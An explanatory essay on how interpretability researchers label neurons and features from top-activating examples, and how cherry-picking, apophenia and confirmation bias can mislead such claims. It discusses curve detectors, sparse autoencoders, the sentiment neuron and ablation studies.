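# Cherry-picking and confirmation bias in claims about what neurons mean

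## How a unit gets its meaning from a handful of examples

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple components. Training, rather than a programmer, adjusts these components over many examples and leaves no description of what each one does, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. A common method is to find the inputs on which a component responds most strongly and write down what they have in common.

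A claim such as "this neuron detects curves" or "this neuron responds to Spider-Man" depends on what somebody saw in a small number of examples and on which components that person chose to write about. The published components may be unusually easy to interpret, and the person reading the examples may have found a theme that isn't there. Researchers disagree about how often either happens and how much damage it does.

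### Units and activations

The most familiar component is the neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through one by hand. The neuron receives three numbers from the previous layer (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), multiplies them by its own weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the products to get 0.666. A rule called ReLU then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs 0.666, which is its activation for this input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activation changes with the input.

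"Unit" is the broader term for any component that outputs a single number. In an image network, the unit is usually a channel, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a map of numbers, and researchers either take the highest number or treat each position as a separate case.

Many neurons don't fit any single description. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

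If that is right, neurons may be the wrong thing to label, and this is the motivation for the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active components from a long list. In the version that *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses, the list has 8,192 entries. Given a layer's activations $z$, the encoder computes

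$$f(z) = \mathrm{TopK}(zW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds $z$ from what is left. Other versions, such as the one in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), get the same sparseness by adding a penalty on the total size of the components. Each component is a sparse autoencoder feature, and the hope is that one feature will stand for one concept. Features usually get their labels in the same way as neurons, though, from the inputs that activate them most.

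### From dataset to label

The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The researcher picks a dataset, runs it through the model and records the unit's activation on every input. For text that means one number per token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The researcher sorts the inputs by activation and keeps the top ten or twenty. These are the top-activating examples, or exemplars.
3. A reader, with the most active words or image regions highlighted, looks for something the examples share.
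4. The reader writes a short description of it, the label.
5. After many units, the researcher chooses a few to print.

*DUNE* (2026) notes that the dataset "defines the potential concepts that can be extracted," which limits a unit's possible labels before anyone looks at the examples. A unit that responds to sheet music will get some other label if the dataset contains no sheet music. Several of the top examples can also be regions of the same image, so twenty examples may come from fewer than twenty images.

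Reading the examples is quick. For *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues typically looked at 20 snippets per neuron, each a few paragraphs long, with the strongest activations in darker red. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They knew this tested only whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation after a brief look, and they expected some false positives. In a note after publication, they became more pessimistic about the method because top examples only show whether a unit has one meaning *when it activates strongly*.

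The reader can also be a language model. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) gives an example in which the researcher takes the ten texts with the highest activation, marks the most active tokens and gives them to a language model, which returns the label "discussion of politics".

*C²R* (2026) first tells its human annotators that each neuron "activates on some particular word/words/substring/concept", then asks for one short sentence covering all the highlighted words. These instructions seem to leave annotators no way to report that they found no pattern. The exercise does include a useful test, in which annotators predict which of 15 further texts should activate the neuron. Failing this test counts against a label, however well it fits the examples it came from.

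### Three places where selection enters

Suppose a layer of a language model has 4,000 neurons, and neuron 1402 activates on 50,000 of the million text snippets in a dataset.

A neuron's label can depend on which examples are shown. The researcher reads the top 20 snippets and finds that 17 are about sailing, or 85%, which is enough to pass the 80% rule. But those 20 are 0.04% of the snippets on which the neuron activates. If the researcher had drawn 20 from the whole range of activations, the sample might have included six about sailing, five from legal contracts, four from knitting patterns and five with no obvious theme. "Sailing" would then have failed the rule, at 30%.

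*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares ordinary neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to approximate a layer's computation. The test measures how distinguishable a unit's examples are. The neurons score about as well as the transcoder features when the test uses only top activations, but noticeably worse when it uses examples from across the activation range.

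A sorted list also leaves out every input on which the unit stays at zero. There may be thousands of sailing snippets that don't activate neuron 1402, and the researcher would never see them. Elhage and colleagues flagged this risk in their own study. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes one such feature, which clearly activates on words like "search" and "looking" but not on several other instances of the same words nearby.

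The top snippet describes a regatta, so "sailing" comes to mind first. The three snippets that don't fit are about a canoe trip, a poem about a river and a wedding speech. Widening the label to "boats" covers the canoe trip, widening it to "water" covers the poem, and the researcher dismisses the wedding speech as noise. Someone who had seen the contracts and the knitting patterns might have proposed "tying and fastening" instead, which covers ropes, binding agreements, yarn and perhaps even the wedding. That could be a better label or just an ingenious story about a polysemantic neuron, and the 20 snippets aren't enough to tell which.

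Munafò, Nosek and colleagues (2017), in *A manifesto for reproducible science*, define apophenia as the tendency to see patterns in random data, and confirmation bias as the tendency to focus on evidence that fits one's expectations or favoured explanation. Apophenia would explain why a reader sees sailing in snippets that have nothing in common, and confirmation bias would explain why a reader broadens "sailing" to "water" rather than give it up. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators of the language model BERT found patterns about as often for random directions (randomly weighted sums of neurons) as for real units.

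Suppose a researcher inspects 200 neurons, finds a clear theme in 12 and prints four of those. This is cherry-picking, which means showing the units or examples that fit a claim and leaving out the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection can lead to it "intentionally or unintentionally". A researcher with room for four panels will naturally pick the four neurons that are easiest to follow. Readers then don't learn the base rate of readable units, which is the share of all units that can be given a label under a stated criterion. The best estimate here is 12 in 200, or 6%, but the figure would look the same if the rate were 60%.

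### Testing a rule with cases that fit it

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the classic demonstration of how people get stuck on a first guess. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing their own sets of three. He said whether each set fitted, and the students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was just "three numbers in increasing order". One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, got a yes each time, and announced that the rule was to add two. Only six students were right at their first announcement; 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. Those six had tried eight sets on average. The others had tried fewer than four, nearly all of which fitted the guess they already had. After being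 told they were wrong, three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Later studies have found similar results, with only about 20% of people solving the task at the first attempt, according to Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*. It is less clear what this shows about human reasoning. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that people follow a "positive test strategy": they check cases where they expect the property to appear, or cases where they know it did. This strategy is often sensible, but it fails in Wason's task because the obvious guesses are narrower than the true rule, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule and gets a yes.

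Whether checking more examples will expose a bad label therefore depends on how the label is wrong. If "sailing" is too narrow for neuron 1402, reading further down the sorted list will reveal the contracts and knitting patterns it also responds to, but testing more sailing texts won't. If "sailing" is too broad because the neuron ignores most sailing texts, the list won't show this at any depth, since it contains only texts that activated the neuron. Somebody has to collect sailing texts independently and test whether they activate it. The usual procedure includes neither this test nor a reading further down the list.

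### "Some" and "most"

How much this matters depends on whether the researcher is claiming that some units have clear meanings (an existence claim) or that a certain share or most of them do (a prevalence claim).

*Zoom In* makes one claim about some neurons and another about the typical neuron. Its best-known examples are curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven separate arguments for that label, only one of which relies on dataset examples. They also fed the neurons synthetic curves, rotated the images to check that activation faded as expected, and read a curve-detecting algorithm off the network's weights. If the arguments hold up, they show that at least some neurons are interpretable, even though Olah and colleagues chose which neurons to study. But they also write that thousands of hours of studying neurons led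 them to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in the layer, is understandable. The seven arguments about curve detectors give that claim very little support. Supporting it would require a count of how many neurons in a sample are understandable, and an account of how the sample was chosen.

Cherry-picking is thus mainly a threat to prevalence claims. Apophenia threatens both prevalence and existence claims, since a neuron with the wrong label isn't evidence for either, and a two-minute look at 20 snippets does little to catch a wrong label. A sentence like "neurons in this layer represent concepts" can be read as either kind of claim, and a reader who sees four clean examples beside it will probably take it as a prevalence claim. Leavitt and Morcos add that even a true existence claim may have little value, because proving that something exists rarely shows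 whether it matters to how the network functions.

Researchers hold broadly three views of how serious the problem is. Olah and colleagues think that close study of chosen neurons is a legitimate way to begin a science, much as early microscopists began by drawing the cells they saw. Leavitt and Morcos think that intuition and hand-picked examples have already led the field to misleading conclusions, and that researchers should instead test falsifiable, preferably quantified hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against alternatives such as a network with random weights.

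## The case for showing hand-picked neurons

When Olah and colleagues wrote *Zoom In*, researchers still disagreed about whether neurons with clear meanings existed. Some treated their existence as almost trivial. Others thought that earlier reports of them were mistaken, or that image networks respond mainly to texture and to patterns people can't see. One neuron with a well-tested label is a counterexample to the sceptics' view, however many other neurons the researchers looked at before choosing it.

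### The microscope argument

The model for this kind of research is the discovery of cells. By Olah and colleagues' account, microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. In 1839, Theodor Schwann made three bold claims in his cell theory, and the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think strong claims are worth stating even at that risk, and they offer three of their own: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

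Olah and Jermyn (2024) give the fullest later defence of this approach in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that interpretability researchers, unlike those in a mature science, don't know which hypotheses are serious enough to test against each other, so they must first find out what kinds of things are there. Numbers can also mislead at this stage. In Olah and Jermyn's own work, summary statistics made a change to sparse autoencoder training look promising, and they realised they had been misled only when they inspected the features.

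One answer to cherry-picking is the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. By this argument, the cells Robert Hooke saw under his microscope would be a real finding "even if he looked at hundreds of other things that were uninteresting".

Picking the best specimens does little harm to an existence claim if the researcher then runs several tests that fail for different reasons, but it does a lot of harm if the only test is the one that led the researcher to pick the neuron. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons, none of which has a real meaning, and a quick look at top-activating examples wrongly passes 5% of them. Someone who searches the whole layer will find 200 apparently clear neurons and can print the best four. If the researcher puts those 200 through a second test, which also wrongly passes 5% but makes its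 mistakes independently of the first, about ten will survive, and a third such test will leave fewer than one.

Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure can't have come from somewhere else. Their example is saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. These maps can look strikingly structured, but much of that structure comes from the original image. A row of top-activating photographs seems open to the same objection, since photographs are full of structure whatever the neuron does. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

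Olah and colleagues describe high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons confused them at first, and they now think the network uses them to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. This is decent evidence that confirmation bias didn't limit them to features they already had in mind. It is weaker evidence against apophenia, because a pattern that isn't there can also be surprising.

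### Seven tests of one label

The model case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them partly because they are easy to test. Curve detectors are only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, anyone can draw an artificial curve, and the layer is close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back. The aim was to persuade sceptics that "at least curve detectors exist".

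*Zoom In* lists seven arguments for the label, each of which could have gone differently if the label had been wrong.

1. The researchers adjusted the pixels of an image to make a neuron activate as strongly as possible, a method called feature visualisation. They got curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. A clock detector would probably have produced hands or numerals, and a neuron with two equally strong triggers should have produced both.
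2. Photographs that strongly activate the neurons reliably contain curves at the expected angle, and photographs that moderately activate them mostly contain flatter or tilted curves. Under a wrong label, other things would have turned up, perhaps only in the middle of the range.
3. The researchers drew curves with different angles, radii and backgrounds. A neuron that really responded to something that accompanies curves in photographs would have stayed quiet. A neuron that responded to any line at the right angle would have activated strongly for straight lines and sharp corners, and these neurons didn't.
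4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose. Ten unrelated neurons that happened to share some curvy top examples wouldn't take over from each other in order.
5. The weights leading into a curve detector show strong positive connections from simpler curve detectors, arranged along the shape of a curve, and negative ones from detectors of the opposite orientation. A second meaning should have appeared as another group of strong connections. The researchers saw none, though there are many small weights whose role they don't understand.
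6. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. If the label were wrong, one would expect connections to things that have nothing to do with curves.
7. The researchers set every weight in a small network by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works. In Cammarata, Goh and colleagues' *Curve Circuits* (2021), these artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and angles. If the account had been wrong, the copy should have behaved differently.

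In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls being able to write the weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". The hand-written copy has around 50,000 parameters and handles variations in colour and texture less well than the original, so it probably captures the core of the mechanism but not all of it.

### Why this beats a row of examples

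A row of top-activating examples shows only a small part of the activation range that the second test covers. For 3b:379, the neuron that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely, many of the strongest examples are clocks, and a reader who saw only those could reasonably conclude that the neuron detects clocks. The drawn curves rule that out, because they contain no clocks and some of them still raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average.

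The drawings also provide evidence that a sorted list doesn't, because somebody chose the curves without first checking whether the neuron responded to them. The claim about the imaginary "sailing" neuron needed this kind of test. However, barely perceptible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which Cammarata and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors are fragile.

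To check the rest of the activation range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 3b:379. The team had drawn a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation. The four categories were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve facing another way. The categories separated fairly cleanly by activation, with clear curves at the high end.

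This procedure guards against both selected examples and a labeller who knows the right answer, but it also turned up many images that activated the neuron even though Cammarata had marked them as containing no curve. The team checked which earlier neurons had driven those activations and concluded that many of the images contained subtle curves the labelling had missed. Labelling errors are quite plausible, because Cammarata had been suffering from afterimages after staring at so many curves, but the re-examination wasn't blind. When the hand labels and the neuron disagreed, the team had a favoured explanation and a flexible way of finding support for it, and they called 3b:379 a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. A second labeller who didn't know the hypothesis would have made the team's conclusion more convincing.

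The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and in most of those only weakly, so strong responses to clear curves are a tiny fraction of what it does. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weight each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, reasoning that larger activations affect the network more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They attribute the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That seems consistent with the label, but a page of perfect arcs would suggest a share much higher than 55%.

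The seven tests aren't fully independent. Arguments from incoming and outgoing weights rely on labels for the neighbouring neurons, many of which researchers assigned less carefully. Reading optimised images is "a bit of a skill", in Cammarata and colleagues' words, so it leaves some room for interpretation. Even so, I find it hard to think of a wrong label that would pass all seven tests. Olah and colleagues claim only that any other stimulus that activates these neurons must be rare or activate them weakly, which I think most sceptics could accept.

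### What the evidence cost

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as two papers on a handful of neurons, written to establish that at least some neurons really are interpretable. The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons, which would take more than 200 papers to cover at two papers for every ten neurons. The actual number would be lower because neurons come in families and the tools can be reused, but nobody is going to study every neuron in a large model this closely. Curve detection is also a very simple task, as the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has objected.

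Cammarata and colleagues reply that the basics are usually easy. They say they understood the curve detectors at first glance, and that an optimised image together with some dataset examples is already strong evidence of what a neuron does. But their months of work confirmed first impressions for only one family of neurons, which they had picked partly because it was easy to study. This doesn't show how often first impressions are right for other neurons.

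Dataset examples suggest that 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side and above, so "tilted circle" is a better label than the one it first seems to deserve. At first it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues present this as a case where interpretation is subjective and requires the researcher's judgement.

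### Letting readers check the selection

Researchers who show chosen neurons can also let readers look at the others. Olah's team sorted all 1,056 neurons in those first five layers into families and let readers click on any neuron to see its strongest connections, partly to answer worries about cherry-picking. This is a real defence for the early layers, because the catalogue includes the neurons that are hard to describe, such as many in mixed3b. But the team spent only a few minutes on some neurons and calls some of the families categories of convenience, so some labels could be wrong even though nobody hid the failures.

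Public browsers also cover units that nobody has labelled by hand. OpenAI Microscope displays optimised images and dataset examples for the neurons of image networks. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published pages for every feature of 90 sparse autoencoders trained on small language models. A sceptical reader can open twenty pages at random and check whether the features look like the ones in the paper.

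Showing randomly chosen units addresses the choice of units but not apophenia, since the reader still has to decide whether the examples on a page share a theme. Bricken and colleagues' pages help somewhat by including examples from several levels of activation. Another view takes 25 texts and lists every feature active on each token, so a reader can see what the features do on ordinary text that nobody chose to illustrate them.

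The simplest safeguard is to disclose that the examples were hand-picked. Elhage and colleagues describe the individual neurons they present as "a few selected examples", and add that they aren't highly confident in most of the labels. Bricken and colleagues write that the features they study in detail are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Both groups keep these examples separate from their estimates of how many units are readable, which they base on blind ratings.

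Bricken and colleagues sensibly chose contexts that a simple program could recognise, so that the test wouldn't depend on a person reading examples. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Arabic share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the feature also affects the model's predictions.

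This is about the best way to select features for an existence proof, because choosing testable ones allowed a stricter test. But it makes the chosen features a poor guide to the others. A feature whose context can be defined by a set of characters may well be cleaner than one for, say, text about fantasy games, which Bricken and colleagues mention as hard to test in this way.

### How far the early examples generalised

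*Zoom In* warns against an "overly rosy picture" and calls polysemantic neurons a major challenge. It describes its evidence that the same features form in different networks as anecdotal, and it leaves open whether the low-level features that Olah and colleagues had seen recur are the exception or the rule. But its claim about the typical neuron appears alongside some of the best-supported labels in the field, which makes the claim look better supported than it is.

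Later work by overlapping groups of researchers was much less optimistic about neurons. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that many neurons, especially in language models, don't appear to correspond to understandable concepts. They also reported almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary language models, despite significant effort. A year later Bricken and colleagues, again including Olah, wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

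Even the curve family turned out to be incomplete. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the angles that the ten neurons cover, which they attributed partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill in gaps. Studying individual neurons had not revealed these detectors, even though the curve family is the best understood in the network.

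Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when the team first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Anyone who had estimated the share of interpretable neurons in that layer from the curve detectors, which are in the same network, would have arrived at a figure that was much too high.

In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition. He attributes the muddle in InceptionV1's late layers mostly to flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools, and doesn't conclude that the original optimism was misplaced. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable.

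So views of the typical neuron have changed from understandable to unnatural and, for Cammarata at least, back to understandable, while the evidence about the ten curve detectors has hardly changed. The new figure is a claim about how common interpretable neurons are, and it depends on what counts as "easily interpretable" and who decides. A rate close to 100% could mean that nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, or that the readers can find a theme in almost anything.

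## The case that hand-picked neurons mislead

Leavitt and Morcos argue that a vivid picture makes people feel they have understood a network whether or not the picture is accurate, and that researchers too often stop there. They still want researchers to use intuition, which they regard as the starting point for good hypotheses.

### What people assume when they see a striking picture

People who see a picture of the input that most strongly activates a neuron tend to assume that the picture represents how the neuron behaves, that the neuron has a distinct function, and that the rest of the network works similarly. Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers often leave all three assumptions untested.

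A picture made by feature visualisation can mislead even when the method works perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, about a neuron that responds to random static. The method may produce a plain grey square for this neuron, because mid-grey is the most likely value for each individual pixel. Anyone who saw only the square would conclude that the neuron detects grey.

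Even an accurate description of what a neuron responds to doesn't show that the network uses the neuron, since a neuron can respond reliably to cats while the network recognises cats by other means. It also doesn't show that other neurons or other networks are similar. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most studies of circuits look at a single model, often at a single point in its training. Usually nobody knows whether the same circuit exists in a larger model or in one that started from different random weights.

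Saliency maps are Leavitt and Morcos's main example of a method that looked better than it was. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and people naturally find edges meaningful. This shows that a method can be popular and visually convincing while revealing very little about the network, though it doesn't show that neuron labels are wrong.

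### Inkblots and small decisions

Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. A researcher who expects a neuron to detect faces may see faces in a blurry image that someone else would call fruit.

They also worry about "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology for the many small decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. For the imaginary "sailing" neuron, a researcher has to decide how many snippets to read, whether a canoe trip counts, whether to discard the wedding speech, how broadly to word the label, and whether to try another dataset if the first is unclear. Five such decisions with two options each allow 32 versions of the analysis. If each version had an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a clear meaning, there would be an 81% chance that at least one did. The real figure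 would be lower because the versions overlap, but it would still be above 5%, even if the researcher did nothing dishonest.

### Enough neurons for any story

Stephen Casper, who objected that curve detection is a very simple task, also argues that a network has so many neurons and weights that a patient researcher can find some to fit almost any story. For instance, 16 million weights connect two layers of 4,000 neurons each. If one weight in 100,000 happens to join two neurons whose labels make a sensible pair, such as "wheel" and "car", the researcher can choose from 160 plausible circuits, even if the network recognises cars in some other way.

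Statisticians handle this by demanding stronger evidence when they test more hypotheses. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false positive among 16 million weights to 5% would mean allowing each weight a chance of only about one in 320 million. Casper complains that *Zoom In* presents selected circuits without any such correction. One would have been hard to make, since researchers don't count the neurons they glance at and pass over.

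Casper also notes that a working subnetwork can be easy to find. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting unhelpful weights, without adjusting the rest, can leave a network that performs a task. So a subnetwork that does the task in isolation is fairly weak evidence about how the full network does it.

This argument is strongest against claims about circuits that rest mainly on a few pictures and a plausible story. It is much weaker against the work on curve detectors, which passed several tests that a coincidence would probably have failed. Casper says that work left little room for plausible doubt. He accepts that examples help readers build intuition, but he objects to papers that make hand-picked examples their central evidence.

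He also worries that, over time, researchers who judge methods by their best examples will come to prefer methods with impressive best cases, even if those methods do badly on a typical neuron. This matters a lot for safety work, where the aim is to find faults that nobody has anticipated. In 2023, Casper and colleagues evaluated methods differently. They planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier and asked people to identify them in a multiple-choice test, using images from nine interpretability methods. Three of the four feature visualisation methods did poorly, although feature visualisation has produced some of the field's best-known pictures. Even the better methods had average success rates below 50%.

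Readers can't easily detect the selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines a different kind of explanation, which tells people what change to an input would have changed a model's decision. It concludes that cherry-picking can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency. Repeating the stated procedure doesn't help much, because getting the same result can't show that nobody considered and dropped alternatives. Readers of a paper that presents four neurons, which each appear to have a clear meaning, seem to face much the same problem.

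### A preference for human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that people who interpret images of what most activates a neuron have a strong confirmation bias towards concepts they already use. The network may instead rely on features people rarely use, such as a texture typical of sweaters to tell them from shoes.

There is good evidence that networks do use such patterns. A change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which would be very odd if the network relied only on what people see. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts humans don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

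If a unit responds to sweater texture, its top-activating examples will be sweaters, and almost any reader will label it "sweater". The label will also predict the unit's response to new photographs, since new sweaters usually have the same texture. Someone would have to test a cushion with the texture or a sweater without it to expose the mistake, but a reader satisfied with "sweater" has no reason to think of doing so.

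Comparing units with a fixed list of concepts doesn't solve this, because people wrote the list. In network dissection, a method from Bau and colleagues, annotators mark where each concept appears in a set of images, and a program compares the marked regions with those where a unit is most active. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. Bau and colleagues counted a score of just 0.04 as a match, and Freiesleben notes that even their best examples reached only about 0.3. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". The matches weren't pure chance, since scores fell when Bau and colleagues replaced the units with rotated mixtures of them, but a score of 0.04 is weak evidence that a unit represents airplanes.

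Readers sometimes recognise features they had no name for, as Olah and colleagues did with high-low frequency detectors, but those features were visible in the images. If a unit responds to a pattern that people can't see, the reader will have to label whatever visible thing accompanies it.

Freiesleben proposes that a unit represents a concept only if it activates for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions. Top-activating examples provide evidence only about the first condition.

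### Making a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos use neurons that respond selectively to some feature to show how a researcher might turn a vague claim into a testable one.

1. **Very weak:** such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could count against this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything.
2. **Weak:** if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but it doesn't say how many selective neurons would exist by chance, or whether they could exist without mattering.
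3. **Average:** if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. This is a claim about causes, and it names an experiment.
4. **Strong:** removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and more so for the more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on a pattern spread across many neurons, removing that pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

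A collection of neurons that seem to have clear meanings supports only the weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis is much more informative because it compares two explanations, with the result that would favour each specified in advance. However, it depends heavily on removal experiments, and the most famous single neuron in language models shows how hard these can be to interpret.

### The sentiment neuron

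In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the units' final activations whether a review was positive or negative. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive on its own.

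The researchers didn't find this neuron by reading its top-activating examples, and they had good quantitative evidence for its label. That unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They concluded that this one unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value during text generation, the model wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences.

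OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the public announcement, repeated that the neuron contains "almost all of the sentiment signal" and added that the phenomenon was probably a general property of certain large networks. This is a big generalization from one neuron, much like those Leavitt and Morcos warn about.

To test what happens without the sentiment neuron, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on all the units, on every unit except that neuron, and on that neuron alone.

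| Accuracy found by Donnelly and Roegiest (%) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Without the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three datasets and slightly raised it on the other. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a classifier on each group, using the Stanford dataset of short film reviews. Most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment neuron. A hundred units have an advantage over one, but if a single neuron held nearly all the information, random groups, most of which exclude it, shouldn't do this well.

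The table also shows how much the original claim depended on the choice of dataset. On IMDB, the neuron alone comes within a point of the full set of units, but on the other three datasets it falls about three points short. Radford and colleagues based their "almost all" on IMDB, the most favourable of the four, though they may have had good reasons for using it.

The sentiment neuron is real. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model and again found a unit that strongly predicted sentiment, although positive and negative had swapped ends of its range. But it was wrong to infer that the other units contain very little information about sentiment because this one is enough to judge it fairly well.

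Critics have sometimes drawn too much from the re-examination as well. Leavitt and Morcos summarise it as showing that removing the neuron has little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, and Freiesleben cites it in a similar way. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. This shows that other units also carry information about sentiment, but not whether the language model uses those units when it writes or how its writing would change without the neuron.

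### One carrier among several

The natural reply to the critics is that a unit can carry a meaning even if other units carry it too. An earlier dispute about image classifiers concerned much the same point. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that highly selective units were no more important to a network's overall accuracy than units with no clear preference, and perhaps less important. This suggested that researchers were studying the wrong neurons.

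Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also looked at each class separately. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Losses like these barely change an average over 365 classes, since a drop of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average by about 0.06 points.

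Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes is itself a form of selection, since some class will always come last. The result is still convincing because the damage matches the labels. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls hurt the network's recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Freiesleben is less convinced, because the average loss was only around 8% and the 50% loss for waterfalls was an extreme case. But a modest loss is expected if several units contribute to recognizing a class. It is evidence against the claim that one unit *is* the network's concept of a bedroom, but not against labelling a unit "bed".

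Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity, and found that the networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. This is strong evidence that networks don't need selective units. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary networks work, since they may well use the selective units they have.

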